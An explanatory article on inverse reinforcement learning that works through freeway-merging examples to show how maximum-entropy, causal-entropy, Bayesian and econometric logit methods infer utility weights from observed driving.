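# Inferring the weights of a utility function from observed behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning, maximum entropy and traffic data

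## Utility as a weighted sum, and the task of inferring the weights

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. Most versions assume that the agent acts to raise a *utility*, a single number that scores how well things went, and that this number is a sum of measurable components, each multiplied by a weight. For a driver, the components might be speed, comfort and safety. The analyst observes the driving and has to estimate the weights. Engineers use IRL to build machines that drive or fly the way an expert does. Economists and transport researchers use closely related methods to forecast how people will respond to a new tax or toll, and some AI safety researchers hope to learn what people want from their behaviour.

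A driver near the end of an on-ramp has to join a busy freeway. The driver can merge now into a tight gap in the nearest lane or wait for a longer gap some way behind it.

Suppose that three things matter to this driver: the seconds that pass before the car is on the freeway (delay), the seconds of harsh braking or acceleration, and the seconds spent very near another car (closeness). Each of these is a *feature*, a measurable component of utility. Some illustrative numbers:

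| | Delay | Harsh acceleration | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge now | 2 s | 4 s | 3 s |
| Wait | 10 s | 2 s | 1 s |

A *weight* is the amount that one unit of a feature adds to utility or subtracts from it. With $K$ features, the utility of an option is

$$U = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_K f_K,$$

where $f_k$ is the option's amount of feature $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight on it. Put −1 on each second of delay, −1 on each second of harsh acceleration and −2 on each second of closeness. Merging now then scores −2 − 4 − 6 = −12 and waiting scores −10 − 2 − 2 = −14, so the driver merges. A more nervous driver, with −4 on closeness, gets −18 for merging and −16 for waiting, and waits.

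### The merge as a sequence of decisions

Real driving is a series of small decisions, usually modelled as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) introduces IRL with a very similar merge. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the positions and speeds of the merging car and its neighbours, and the length of ramp left. An *action* is what the driver does in one time step of, say, one second, such as speeding up, holding speed, braking or steering across. The *transition* rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. It includes the behaviour of other drivers, since the driver behind the gap may ease off or may close it. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A crude example is "merge if the gap is longer than two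 seconds, otherwise brake". A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions produced by following a policy from the ramp onto the freeway, and is roughly what a camera above the road records.

Each time step brings a *reward*, the utility gained in that step:

$$r(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_K\phi_K(s,a).$$

Here $\phi_k(s,a)$ is the amount of feature $k$ in that one step, for example 1 if the car was too close to another during that second and 0 if it was not. Utility is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory. The weights stay the same from step to step, so they come out of the sum, and what remains for each feature is its *feature total*:

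$$f_k = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \phi_k(s_t,a_t).$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the contribution of later steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$ per second, a second of closeness ten seconds from now counts about a third as much as one now. A merge is so short that there is little reason to discount, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the plain totals in the table.

Because utility is additive, the expected utility of a policy is the weighted sum of its expected feature totals, a result on which much of IRL relies. Two policies with the same average delay, harshness and closeness therefore score the same under every set of weights, even if they feel different to a passenger.

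### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to find the policy with the highest expected utility for a given set of weights. Planning algorithms solve it when the transition rule is known. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error from the rewards it collects, can solve it without knowing the rule. In the inverse problem, the analyst has recorded trajectories and an MDP whose reward is unspecified, and looks for the weights that best explain the trajectories.

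A single observation gives limited information about an unknown weight. If the weights on delay and harsh acceleration stay at −1 and the unknown weight on closeness is −c, merging now scores −6 − 3c and waiting scores −12 − c, so merging is better whenever c is below 3. An analyst who sees the driver merge learns, given the other two weights, that c is below 3, but not how far below. Observing more merges, at gaps of other sizes, narrows the range, although some ambiguity remains with any amount of data.

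The inverse problem also takes more computation than the forward problem, because most methods solve the forward problem again for each set of weights they try. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. For example, the positions and speeds of three cars make six variables. If each can take 50 values, there are more than 15 billion states.

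### What a weighted sum assumes

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the reward in current driving models is typically a weighted linear combination. This form is convenient, but it rests on substantial assumptions about the driver.

A weighted sum fixes an exchange rate between every pair of components. If closeness has a weight of −2 and delay a weight of −1, a second of closeness lowers utility as much as two seconds of delay. The rate is the same for the first second of delay and the hundredth, and for someone out on a Sunday drive and someone late for a flight.

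People who set weights by hand often don't notice the exchange rates they have chosen. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They could calculate how the reward function trades crashes against completed trips in nine of them. Their test compares staying parked with setting out and risking a crash. If parking scores 0, a completed trip 1 and a crash −10, then driving and parking score equally on average when one trip in eleven ends in a crash, and any safer driver should set out. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked. None of the nine required a lower crash rate than that estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, though one was for a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard. Eight research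 teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards, and all had adjusted a linear function by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the trained program drove.

Better weights would have fixed most of that, but other problems come from the form of the function. A plain sum can't represent interactions between features, so a second of closeness lowers utility by the same amount on a wet road as on a dry one. The analyst can fix this by adding closeness on a wet road as a separate feature with its own weight. Nonlinear effects can be handled in a similar way, by using squared acceleration in place of acceleration, or by adding a separate feature for delay beyond ten minutes. The sum has to be linear in the weights, but it can be as nonlinear as the analyst likes in the raw measurements.

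Much therefore depends on the feature list, which the analyst draws up. Knox and colleagues suggest that it could include progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Leaving one of these out of a hand-written reward means treating it as if it didn't matter. If passenger comfort is missing, for example, the trained program may well brake and accelerate hard. Listing the same thing twice is also a mistake, as when a collision penalty and a repair bill both count the same dented door.

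Omitting an influence on behaviour causes a different problem when the weights are being inferred, because its effect can be wrongly attributed to the features that remain. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of how researchers model travel behaviour, gives the example of an inferred taste for staying at home that may reflect childcare or a lack of transport. Similarly, a driver on the ramp who cannot see past a truck may appear to dislike being close to other vehicles.

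Sometimes a weighted sum cannot represent a driver's behaviour. For example, a driver may never enter a gap shorter than one second, no matter how long the wait. If entering such a gap has a weight of −50 and delay has a weight of −1 per second, the model driver will enter the gap once doing so saves more than 50 seconds. A heavier weight only raises this threshold. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the alternative, a hard constraint that multiplies the probability of each trajectory by 1 if it satisfies the limit and by 0 if it does not.

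The distinction between a ban and a penalty matters most when conditions change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers an expert who always takes the second-shortest path. A ban on the shortest path explains this whatever the two lengths are. A penalty explains it only if it exceeds the difference in length, so the penalty may be too small once roadworks lengthen the second path. Tran and colleagues make the related point that a legal prohibition is not necessarily a large negative preference. However, methods that infer constraints, in their standard form, assume that the reward is already known, while IRL sets out to infer it.

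### Predicting, copying and recovering preferences

Researchers fit rewards to behaviour for at least three purposes, and it is easy to take success at one for success at another.

One purpose of inferring the weights is prediction. A self-driving car, for example, has to predict whether the car on the ramp is about to cut in. Arora and Doshi list forecasting taxi routes and pedestrians' movements among the early uses of IRL. If two sets of weights give the same forecast, the forecaster doesn't need to know which is the driver's own, as long as the road and the traffic stay much as they were when the data were collected.

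Another is imitation, where the goal is a machine that performs as well as the expert. The direct method is *behaviour cloning*, which fits a policy to the recorded states and actions without using a reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate its weakness with a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's example routes. A cloned policy may include "turn right at this intersection" but give no useful guidance at an intersection the expert never visited. Small errors also lead the robot into unfamiliar situations, where it makes larger ones. With IRL, the robot could instead learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and apply it anywhere in the city.

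Even so, imitation through IRL does not need the right weights. Let $\mu_E$ be the expert's vector of expected feature totals and $\mu_L$ the learner's. If the true weight vector $w$ has length at most 1, then

$$|w\cdot\mu_L - w\cdot\mu_E| \le \lVert\mu_L - \mu_E\rVert.$$

If a learner's feature totals are within a small distance of the expert's, its utility is therefore within that same distance of the expert's, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this idea and stated that it might never recover the expert's reward function.

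Recovering the preferences themselves is the most demanding purpose, and the only one for which the weights have to be right. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the rate has varied too little for economists to measure the effect of a cut directly from past data. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then simulated the car market under other rates. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Those conclusions depend on the estimated preferences being right. A forecast for a toll or a closed road also depends on the weights, even though it looks like plain prediction. Tran and colleagues warn that a reward which reproduces current behaviour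 may not predict behaviour under either change.

### Where the problem came from

Control theorists were the first to study this problem. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find every objective for which a given rule for controlling a system is the best one. He solved it for linear systems with a single control variable and a quadratic loss.

Econometricians came to the question through consumer choice. In 1973, Daniel McFadden modelled people as choosing among alternatives to maximise a utility that the analyst only partly observes, so their choices look partly random. John Rust extended this in 1987 to decisions that unfold over time. In machine learning, Stuart Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) supplied the first algorithms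 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to use it to teach machines skills and to find out what reward a natural system is maximising. Rawat and Rust survey both literatures and conclude that econometrics and machine learning arrived independently at similar mathematics. Economists, however, mostly want to predict the effects of untried policies, while machine-learning researchers mostly want agents that perform well.

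AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, took up IRL because people find it hard to write down what they want. Rawat and Rust cite an example from earlier work on learning from human feedback: nobody knows what reward function would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined suggest that experts struggle with this too. If a machine could infer the weights from how people act, nobody would have to write them out. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the most general version of this hope, in which a system learns a representation of human preferences from raw observations of human behaviour. The same article stresses that any such inference needs an assumption about how a person's reward relates to what the person does. The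 simplest assumption is that people always take the best option, but a single careless merge by a driver refutes it. The maximum-entropy method instead uses an assumption that allows for mistakes.

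## Maximum entropy: how matched feature totals yield weights

Suppose a camera records one driver joining the same freeway every morning, in traffic so regular that the options never change. The driver can merge abruptly, late or moderately. The two features that matter are delay, in seconds, and *jerk*, in arbitrary units. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a lurch.

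| Merge | Delay | Jerk | Share of mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 0 | 2 | 20% |
| Late | 2 | 0 | 30% |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The average feature totals are 1.1 for delay and 0.65 for jerk. The driver presumably dislikes both, so it is convenient to write utility as

$$U = -(w_d \cdot \text{delay} + w_j \cdot \text{jerk}),$$

where a positive weight means a dislike.

### What earlier methods left open

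Ng and Russell's 2000 formulation looks for weights that make the recorded behaviour optimal. Setting every weight to zero always works, because all options then tie for best, but it implies that the driver cares about nothing. No other weights work for this driver, who merges differently on different mornings, because all three merges would have to tie. The abrupt and late merges tie only if the two weights are equal. At a shared weight $w$, the three utilities are $-2w$, $-2w$ and $-1.5w$, which are equal only when $w$ is zero.

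Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method matches the expert's average feature totals, but different mixtures of behaviour can produce the same averages. Suppose the ramp also allowed a fourth merge, with 1 second of delay and 1 unit of jerk. The driver could use it for anything from 0 to 40% of merges, in place of equal numbers of abrupt and late ones, without changing either average. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that feature matching alone gives no reason to prefer one of these mixtures to another.

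Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) looked for weights under which the recorded behaviour beats every alternative by a margin, with a wider margin for alternatives that differ more. This gives a single answer, but it assumes that one behaviour is clearly best, which isn't true for the driver in the table. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, compared the margin method with a maximum-entropy method on a simulated helicopter. They made five imperfect flights by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller, then fitted a cost function to the flights with each method. The margin method produced a poor controller, because no cost function had an optimal flight that matched the noisy ones. The maximum-entropy controller did at least as well as the recorded flights on the true cost, and often better. The true cost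 had the same quadratic form as the fitted one, so this is evidence about noisy actions, not about missing features.

### From matched averages to weights

Ziebart and colleagues' idea in 2008 was to keep the feature matching and to choose among the matching distributions by *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a distribution $P$ over trajectories $\tau$,

$$H(P) = -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau).$$

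Entropy is zero when one trajectory is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Of the distributions that match the observed feature averages, the one with the highest entropy adds no preference among trajectories beyond what those averages require.

The derivation is short if every action has a certain result. Let $\tilde f_k$ be the observed average of feature $k$. The problem is to maximise $H(P)$ subject to two conditions: the model's average of each feature equals $\tilde f_k$, and the probabilities sum to one. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each condition, here $w_k$ for feature $k$ and $\lambda$ for the sum:

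$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) + \sum_k w_k\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) f_k(\tau) - \tilde f_k\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + w\cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0,$$

and therefore

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{w\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau} e^{w\cdot f(\tau)}.$$

The normalising sum $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The multipliers appear where a utility function has its weights, so the analyst can read $w\cdot f(\tau)$ as the utility of the trajectory. Trajectories with equal utility get equal probability, and each extra unit of utility multiplies a trajectory's odds by $e$, about 2.7.

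The derivation starts from average feature totals and a rule for spreading probability over trajectories, and makes no assumption about what drivers want. To call the multipliers preferences, the analyst must also assume that the probability of a driver choosing a trajectory really does grow exponentially with its utility.

The same weights come out of ordinary maximum likelihood. If the analyst starts from the exponential formula and asks which weights make the recorded trajectories most probable, the average log-probability per trajectory is

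$$L(w) = w\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(w).$$

Its slope in the direction of weight $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \tilde f_k - \sum_\tau P(\tau) f_k(\tau),$$

the observed feature total minus the expected one. The slope is zero exactly when the totals match. The second derivatives of $L$ are minus the covariances of the features under the model, so $L$ has no false summits, and an algorithm that climbs it can't get stuck below the top. It can have a flat ridge, if some combination of features is the same on every trajectory.

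Another argument for maximum entropy, which doesn't depend on taste, uses *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. For the exponential formula, the loss on a trajectory is $\log Z - w\cdot f(\tau)$. Its average depends only on the average feature totals, so it is the same for every true distribution that matches them. If the true distribution is the maximum-entropy one, any other forecast has a higher average loss. Maximum entropy therefore has the smallest worst-case average loss among all forecasts that use only the average feature totals. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey proved a version of this result for sequences of decisions. An analyst who has the full record, not just its averages, may be able to do better.

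### The three merges worked through

In the exponential formula, the logarithm of the odds between two options equals their difference in utility. For moderate against abrupt, and moderate against late, this gives

$$-w_d + 1.5\,w_j = \log\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.916, \qquad w_d - 0.5\,w_j = \log\frac{0.5}{0.3} \approx 0.511.$$

Adding the two equations gives $w_j \approx 1.43$, and then $w_d \approx 1.22$. The driver acts as if one unit of jerk were about as bad as 1.17 seconds of delay.

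With three options and two features, only one distribution matches the averages, so entropy plays no part in selecting it. With the fourth merge, more than one distribution can match, and maximum entropy selects among them. Suppose that this merge is available, the driver never takes it, and the averages are still 1.1 and 0.65. The model now predicts the fourth merge on 16% of mornings, the abrupt merge on 12%, the late one on 22% and the moderate one on 50%. It matches the averages exactly but gets the driver's behaviour wrong. Adding the unused option also raises the weights to 1.95 for delay and 2.26 for jerk.

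In larger problems the analyst cannot solve for the weights by hand and instead adjusts them step by step to increase the likelihood. If both weights start at zero in the three-merge example, the model gives each merge a probability of one third, so the expected delay is 1 and the expected jerk is 0.83. The real driver has more delay (1.1) and less jerk (0.65). Because of the minus sign in the utility function, the slope for each weight is the expected value minus the observed value, which gives $-0.1$ for delay and $+0.18$ for jerk. The first step therefore makes the delay weight negative, as if the driver preferred more delay.

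This happens because the features are correlated. Among these merges, less jerk usually comes with more delay, so a driver who avoids jerk also accumulates delay. At zero weights, the model has no penalty on jerk to account for that delay. After one step of size 1, it penalises jerk and predicts more delay (1.18) than the driver shows. The next step pushes the delay weight back up, and it is positive after the third. Progress is slow from there, and the weights take about 150 steps to come within 1% of their final values.

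The same correlation limits how precisely the analyst can estimate the weights from a finite record. With 100 recorded mornings, the standard error is about 0.4 on each weight but only about 0.14 on the difference between them. The analyst would learn fairly well how the driver trades jerk against delay, but would learn much less about how strongly the driver dislikes both.

Sometimes no finite weights fit best. If the driver had taken the moderate merge every morning, larger weights would always fit better, since they push that merge's probability closer to one. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights. Ziebart and colleagues, citing Dudík and Schapire, note that such a penalty is equivalent to letting the model's averages differ slightly from the observed ones, which is sensible anyway when the observed averages come from a small sample.

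### The algorithm

Real problems have too many trajectories to list. A driver who makes 20 decisions with two options each can follow more than a million. The algorithm therefore works through states rather than whole trajectories, repeating three operations until the feature totals match.

The *backward pass* starts at the end of the trip, where the value $V$ is zero, and works towards the beginning:

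$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking that action and carrying on from there, and $e^{V(s)}$ is the normalising sum over every trajectory that starts at $s$. The probability of each action is then

$$\pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

The equation for $V$ is the *soft Bellman equation*. The ordinary Bellman equation, which planning algorithms use to find the best policy, takes the maximum over actions instead of the logarithm of a sum.

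For example, a driver might first decide whether to merge abruptly and, if not, choose a moment later between the moderate and the late merge. At the fitted weights, the utilities are $-2.85$ (abrupt), $-1.94$ (moderate) and $-2.45$ (late). The backward pass starts with the later decision, whose value is $\log(e^{-1.94}+e^{-2.45}) \approx -1.47$. This is higher than the value of either merge alone because the model assigns value to having both options. With values of $-1.47$ for waiting and $-2.85$ for merging abruptly, the modelled driver waits 80% of the time, then takes the moderate merge with probability 0.625. The overall probability of a moderate merge is therefore 50%, as in the table.

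The *forward pass* turns the policy into expected feature totals. It starts with probability one on the ramp, or with the observed mix of starting states, and passes that probability on through the policy and the transition rule:

$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

$D_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$. Multiplying each visit by the features of the actions taken there, and adding up, gives the expected totals. The *weight update* then moves each weight by a small multiple of the gap between observed and expected:

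$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(\tilde f - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f]\big).$$

Road networks add a complication because drivers can go round in circles. If every intersection offers three exits, the number of routes triples with each extra road segment. Unless each segment lowers utility by more than $\log 3$, about 1.1, the number of long routes grows at least as fast as their relative probability falls, and the normalising sum is infinite. Giving every road a negative reward therefore doesn't guarantee a finite sum. Ziebart and colleagues modelled Pittsburgh taxi routes on a network of more than 300,000 road segments, and limited the problem by considering only a set of reasonably good paths.

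### Bayesian IRL and choices made one at a time

Ramachandran and Amir published another probabilistic method, *Bayesian IRL*, in 2007. It starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and updates it on the recorded actions, so it returns a probability distribution over rewards, whereas maximum entropy returns one set of weights. This is an advantage when there is little data. However, Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Bayesian IRL is hard to scale and that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple settings.

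The two methods also model choices differently. Bayesian IRL applies the same exponential formula to each action, but it computes $Q$ with the ordinary Bellman equation, as if the driver would act perfectly from the next step on. In the two-stage merge, holding off is then worth $-1.94$, the value of the best merge still to come, rather than $-1.47$. At the same weights, the model driver holds off 71% of the time, and the probabilities of the three merges are 29% (abrupt), 27% (late) and 45% (moderate). Ziebart, Maas and colleagues note in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that finding the single most likely weights under this model is not a convex problem, so a search can stop at a local peak.

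Their 2008 paper gives a simple example against modelling choices this way. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. One separates from the others at the start, and the other two divide later. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The one-choice-at-a-time model gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each, and it gives different probabilities for the return trip, where the forks come in the opposite order.

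The dependence on direction is hard to defend, but equal thirds are not obviously right either. If the two later routes share most of their length, a driver may regard them as almost the same route. Tran and colleagues describe how transport researchers have long corrected for such overlap, by adjusting the utility of routes that share roads or by letting the unobserved parts of their utilities be correlated. Plain maximum entropy does not correct for overlap unless the analyst adds it as a feature.

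### Random outcomes and causal entropy

So far every action has had a certain result. That is a fair approximation for routes through a road network, but at a merge the driver behind may close the gap. A trajectory's probability then depends on the driver's choices and on chance, and the entropy of the trajectories includes both. Gleave and Toyer write it as a sum:

$$H(\text{trajectories}) = H(\text{transitions}) + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]}_{\text{causal entropy}}.$$

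Maximising trajectory entropy rewards an action merely for having an unpredictable result. Suppose braking always yields a utility of $-1$, while accelerating towards a gap yields 0 if the gap stays open and $-2$ if it closes, with equal chances. Both actions average $-1$, but accelerating gets a bonus equal to the entropy of a coin toss, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the model driver accelerates two times out of three.

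Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper used an approximation for random transitions that multiplies $e^{U}$ by the probability of the transitions along the way, and it has a similar bias. Accelerating scores $\tfrac12 e^{0} + \tfrac12 e^{-2} \approx 0.57$ and braking scores $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, so the model driver accelerates 61% of the time. The exponential gives the lucky outcome much more influence than the unlucky one, as if the driver could influence whether the gap closed. If a real driver accelerates only half the time, an analyst who uses either version has to adjust the weights to fit the lower rate, perhaps by exaggerating the dislike of closeness.

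Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's repair in 2010 was to maximise the causal entropy alone, which is the randomness in the driver's own choices. Each choice may depend on what has happened so far and not on what happens next. In the algorithm, only one line changes:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The model now averages the values of chance outcomes rather than their exponentials. Braking and accelerating both have $Q=-1$, so the model driver does each half the time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the change as removing "bonus entropy", which would otherwise draw a policy towards highly random states. When every action has a certain result, there is no bonus to remove, and the 2008 and 2010 models are identical, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. Studies of routes on a fixed network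 can therefore use either model, but studies of merging need the 2010 causal model.

### The same model in econometrics

Economists had already derived these equations from the random-utility models of McFadden and Rust. In these models, the driver adds a shock $\varepsilon(a)$ to $Q(s,a)$ for each action and always picks the action with the highest total. The choice looks random to the analyst only because the analyst doesn't observe the shocks, which might come from, for example, a glimpse of brake lights ahead.

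Suppose that the shocks are independent and follow a *Gumbel distribution*, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, with scale $\sigma$ and mean zero. Then

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}, \qquad V(s) = \sigma\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma},$$

where $V(s)$ is the average value of the best option, shocks included. Economists call this *dynamic logit*. At $\sigma=1$ these are the equations of the backward pass. The scale $\sigma$ is the noise scale, which the derivation from entropy had silently set to one, and behaviour depends only on the ratio of the weights to it.

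*A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks* (2020) proves in general that a decision process with an entropy bonus and one with Gumbel shocks lead to the same choice probabilities. *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) derives the soft Bellman equation from both the entropy bonus and Gumbel shocks, and cites McFadden's proof of a converse. If the shocks are independent draws from one distribution, and choices always follow the exponential formula, then under a technical condition that distribution must be Gumbel.

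The equivalence also means that the entropy bonus, $\sigma$ times the entropy of the choice, is the average unseen utility the driver gains by taking each action when the shocks make it the best option. When the driver takes action $a$, its shock averages $-\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$. At $\sigma=1$, this is about 0.7 for an action taken half the time and about 4.6 for one taken one time in a hundred. Weighting these averages by how often the driver takes each action gives the entropy bonus.

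Applied to a road network, dynamic logit becomes the *recursive logit* model that Fosgerau and colleagues published in 2013. The state is the current road, the actions are the roads that lead out of it, and the trip ends at the destination. Tran and colleagues show how the choices at each intersection combine. Each has probability $e^{(Q-V)/\sigma}$, and when these are multiplied along a route the intermediate values cancel, leaving

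$$P(\text{route}) = e^{\,(U(\text{route}) - V(\text{start}))/\sigma}.$$

This is the maximum-entropy distribution over routes, which transport researchers can now fit without listing the routes. The cancellation requires deterministic transitions, no discounting, and utilities under which drivers do not circle forever.

The shocks also have to be independent from one step to the next, but in driving they often aren't. A truck that blocks the driver's view in one second probably still blocks it in the next. Rawat and Rust say that computational convenience motivates both the independence assumption and the Gumbel shape. Models with persistent shocks exist, but they take much more computation to fit.

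### What the randomness stands for

The equations do not show why the driver's choices vary, and researchers have interpreted the randomness in at least three ways. Econometricians attribute it to utility that the analyst cannot observe. Bayesian IRL treats it as error, with a model driver who sometimes fails to take the best action. Much of machine learning builds in a preference for randomising, called an entropy bonus. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the bonus began in machine learning as a practical trick to keep programs exploring, and a theoretical justification came only decades later.

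The same data and weights can support opposite policy conclusions, depending on whether variation in the driver's choices is read as unseen utility or as error. Suppose a road authority allows only the moderate merge. If the variation reflects unseen utility, the driver had good reasons for the other merges on the days they happened, and the rule makes the driver worse off. The average value of a free choice is $\log\sum e^{U} \approx -1.24$ and the moderate merge alone is worth $-1.94$, a loss of 0.69, which is equivalent to 0.57 seconds of delay. If the variation is error, the rule makes the driver better off. It raises average utility from $-2.27$ to $-1.94$, which is equivalent to about 0.27 seconds less delay.

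A taste for randomness gives the same loss of 0.69 as unseen utility, because under this reading the driver misses the variety. An analyst could distinguish the two by installing better sensors. If the unexplained variation came from unseen utility, it would shrink as the sensors recorded more of that utility, but variation from a real taste for randomness would remain however much they recorded. Rawat and Rust doubt that people have such a taste, because it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. They point to a more plausible related model, Matějka and McKay's from 2015, in which learning about the options takes effort and entropy measures that effort. It gives choice probabilities of the same exponential form, but it covers a single decision and does not carry over directly to a sequence.

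The variation in drivers' choices seems most likely to come from a mixture of unseen utility and error. Drivers sometimes merge abruptly for a reason that no camera records, and sometimes because they misjudge the gap. Fitting a model to their choices alone cannot determine how much of the variation comes from each.

### When likelihood and feature matching part ways

When transitions are deterministic, matching the feature totals and maximising the likelihood give the same fit. Accounts of maximum causal entropy often extend this result to random transitions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows when that is correct.

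They compare two ways to score a set of weights. The *min-max* form takes the policy that does best under those weights, entropy bonus included, and measures how far the recorded behaviour falls short of it:

$$\min_w\,\max_\pi\;\Big\{\, w\cdot\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] + H(\pi) - w\cdot\tilde f \,\Big\}.$$

Its slope is the difference between expected and observed feature totals, so the algorithm above solves this form. The likelihood form scores the weights by the probability they give to each recorded action, given the state in which the driver took it. The two forms agree if transitions are certain. If transitions are random, they differ by the value of the state that followed each action minus the value the driver could have expected. This difference is due to luck, and it averages out with unlimited data but not in a small sample.

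If gaps close unusually often during a week of recording, the observed delay will be high for reasons unrelated to the driver, and a fit that matches it will understate how much the driver dislikes delay. The likelihood form avoids this error because it depends only on what the driver did in each situation.

However, the likelihood form can lose the single peak that makes maximum entropy easy to fit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a counterexample with two time steps and one recorded trajectory. The loss (minus the log-likelihood, so lower is better) is 1.29 at one pair of weights, 1.48 at another, and 1.64 halfway between them. Because the loss is higher in between, a search that only moves downhill can end up on the wrong side. The min-max form stays convex for any transitions.

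They also prove that the squared error of the min-max weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories, if the weights are identified. Their measure of error gives little importance to changes in the weights that barely affect behaviour. Under random transitions, the likelihood form may well use the data more efficiently, but nobody has shown how to compute it reliably. They leave open whether any algorithm can be both efficient and tractable. For data on merging traffic, it would be sensible to start a likelihood fit from the min-max weights and check how far the fit moves from them.

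### Continuous driving

Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so the normalising sum over trajectories becomes an integral. For a five-second merge with both controls recorded ten times a second, this integral has 100 dimensions. Even if each recorded value were limited to ten possibilities, there would be $10^{100}$ trajectories to sum over.

The integral has an exact solution when the state changes linearly with the controls, apart from Gaussian noise, and the reward is quadratic. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey show that the backward pass then reduces to a sequence of matrix calculations. Following another car on a straight road comes close to meeting these conditions if the features are squared deviations from a preferred gap and speed. Merging doesn't, because the driver's closeness to several cars is far from a quadratic function of the driver's position.

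A common approach is to pretend that utility is quadratic close to the recorded trajectory. Let $g$ be the slope of utility with respect to the $n$ control values at that trajectory, and let $M$ be minus the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply utility falls away on either side. If transitions are certain and $M$ is positive definite, the integral becomes that of a Gaussian curve, and

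$$\log P(\tau) \approx -\tfrac12\, g^{\top}M^{-1}g + \tfrac12\log\det M - \tfrac n2\log 2\pi.$$

The first term penalises weights under which a small change in steering or braking would have improved the trajectory. The second favours weights under which nearby trajectories are clearly worse. All-zero weights, which were a problem for the earliest formulation, make every trajectory equally good, so $\det M$ is zero and the log-probability falls to minus infinity.

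The approximation does not require a list of alternatives. It assumes only that the driver did nearly as well as possible among similar manoeuvres, and it does not compare the chosen manoeuvre with dissimilar ones. A driver who pulls in behind a truck could perhaps have pulled in ahead of it, but no small adjustment turns one manoeuvre into the other, so the fit contains no information about why the driver preferred to go behind.

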